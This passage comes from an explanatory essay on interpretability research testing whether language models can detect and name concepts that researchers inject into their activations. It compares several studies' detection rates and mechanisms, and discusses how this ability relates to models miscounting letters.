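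The model attributed 37.6% of injections to the prompt, which is a bigger problem for Lindsey's interpretation. This suggests that even when the model detects a disturbance, it often can't identify the source. Singh and colleagues conclude that the test doesn't establish introspection, though they don't claim to have shown that models lack it.

### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lindsey's success rate combines two abilities, reporting an injection and naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the two have different causes. On their account, the model detects that something is unusual but has no reliable access to what it is, and when it names the concept correctly, this is because the injection has made that word more likely.

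Their main evidence comes from wrong guesses. About 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should instead be related to it, such as "flour" for "bread". Lindsey had already found that when a version of Claude Opus 4 with less training to refuse requests reported injections that hadn't happened, its most common guesses were "apple" and "elephant".

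In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok" after the instructions with the concept word, so that "Bread" appeared in the conversation for no apparent reason. At the layer where this helped most, Qwen named the injected concept 23.8% of the time instead of 6.1%. Its rate of detecting injections rose less, by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. Without an injection, the stray word never led either model to report one. That counts against the idea that models report an injection whenever anything looks odd, although one stray word is a much weaker disturbance than Singh and colleagues' prompts.

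The two abilities also differ in timing. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began its answer, the model named the concept correctly far less often. In another experiment, wrong names appeared earlier in the answers than correct ones, possibly because the injection takes time to override the model's default guess.

An injection can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey checked for this with 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and found no increase in positive answers. Lederman and Mahowald used questions closer to the original question about injected thoughts. At one setting that worked well for detection, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts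 more often than either. At many other layers, however, it said "yes" just as often when asked whether another model had received an injection, so part of the detection rate at those layers comes from a bias toward "yes".

The models may also detect some injections that they fail to report. When they answered "no", the logit lens showed that "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers than it was without an injection. The late layers then reversed this, much as they seem to do with some list counts.

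### Mechanisms for detection

Macar and colleagues found that in Gemma 3 27B, a group of features they call gates promotes the answer "no" by default. Injecting a vector activates many other features in the layers just after the injection, and these suppress the gates. This mechanism is more elaborate than a general bias, in which the vector might simply push the model towards positive answers.

To test this account, they reset the gates to their normal values during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from a run with an injection into a run without one, the model reported an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Features that directly promote "yes" had almost no effect.

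The features that suppress the gates differ from one concept to another. For "granite", they include features for geological terms. Detection also varies by concept, from 97% for "trees" to 0% for "monuments". The mechanism is therefore sensitive to which concept the researchers inject, although the gates may signal only that something is unusual. That possibility fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models detect more than they can name. Resetting the gates also had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept when the researchers made it start its answer with "Yes", which fits the same finding.

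The ability seems to come from training on pairs of better and worse answers. Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B at successive stages of training, and it reported injections more often than it raised false alarms only after this stage, and then by only about 10 percentage points. Chat training may also hide some of the ability by teaching models to deny that they have thoughts. Suppressing the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%. Adding one trained vector to a layer raised detection by 75 points on concepts that were not in its training data, with no false alarms. This result is harder to interpret because the training examples showed the model correct reports, but such a small addition suggests that most of the mechanism already existed.

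*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the yes-or-no question with a multiple-choice one. The researchers show a model ten labelled tokens and inject a concept at one of them, or at none. The model has to answer with the label of the affected token or "none". Only the first token of its answer counts, so it can't draw on what it has already written, and no other model has to judge the result. Guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time.

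| Model | Finds the affected token | Correctly answers "none" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |

These are averages over six sets of labels, and some sets gave much worse results. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama reported an affected token in 87% of the trials without an injection. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the rates would be lower for concepts in general.

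A bias towards "yes" can't explain how the models choose among ten positions. The size of the disturbance can't explain it either, because random vectors of the same size left accuracy below chance. This is evidence against the simple size detector that Singh and colleagues imagine, at least for these models. When Zou and colleagues wrote the concept word in one of the ten positions without injecting anything, the models rarely picked it out. This partly answers the objection about prompts, though a word in a list is much less intrusive than an instruction to be obsessed with it.

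In each model, Zou and colleagues found 32 attention heads that affect whether the model reports any position, and one or two later heads that help select which position it reports. They then copied the first group's outputs from a run with an injection at one token, and the second group's outputs from a run with an injection at a different token. The models named the second group's token in 38% to 40% of trials and the first group's in 3% to 5%. These results support a division between detecting a disturbance and describing it, in this case by its location.

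Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They count detecting a change in one's own activations as introspection if the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on the model's own output, and isn't a direct translation of the change into words. Singh and colleagues require the model to represent the change as a change in its own states. The mechanistic studies make it unlikely that a general bias toward answering "yes" explains the whole effect, but they can't settle which definition is right.

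### Does miscounting letters count against introspection?

A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" could still report on a concept injected into its activations, because what a human reader can see in the conversation is a poor guide to what is easy for a model. Tokens hide the word's letters from the model, while an injected concept is directly in its residual stream.

The two tasks also require different operations. To detect an injection, a model has to register that its activations don't fit the context, and it doesn't need to spell or add anything up to do that.

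The difference is clear in Zou and colleagues' task, where the model must also locate the change. Each of the ten tokens has its own position, so an attention head can attend to the token after the affected one and help select its label. The letters inside a token have no positions of their own, so no head can attend to the second r in "berry". With digits in order, Llama 3.1 8B found the affected token 71.6% of the time. In CharBench, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B found the first occurrence of a letter only 54.2% of the time. The tests are too different for a precise comparison, but the smaller model's success shows that locating a change in activations doesn't require skill at locating letters.

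A model can also count letters without introspection, since spelling the word out or running Python doesn't involve reporting on its activations. The two abilities seem to come from different training, too. Models learn spelling from ordinary text, while OLMo began to detect injections reliably only after training on pairs of answers. Testing letter counting at the same stages of training would show whether the two abilities develop separately, but no one appears to have done this.

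Miscounted lists are more relevant, because probes could often recover the correct count from the activations. These errors count against a general ability to report whatever the activations contain, though they don't show that a model can't detect an injected concept. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, offer a possible explanation. They find that only a small part of what a model represents is in a form that it can readily put into words and use in flexible reasoning. Much of the rest supports automatic processing.

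Lindsey's vectors probably favour the part of the activations that is easy to report, because he recorded them just as the model was about to talk about the concept. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues mention the length of a line in characters as an example of low-level bookkeeping. If such a count lies outside the reportable part, a model could use it to break lines correctly but be unable to state it. Some information about counting seems to be reportable, though. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, their method found "halfway" and "done" in its activations, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer.

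An experiment could test both abilities on the same planted content. Researchers could inject the concept "seven" while a model counts the letters in a visible five-letter word, asking for the count in some runs and for any injected thought in others. If the count moved towards seven but the model reported no injection, the planted number would have affected its answer without the model being able to report the cause. If the model reported "seven" as an injected thought but still counted five letters, it would have kept the planted number separate from the text.
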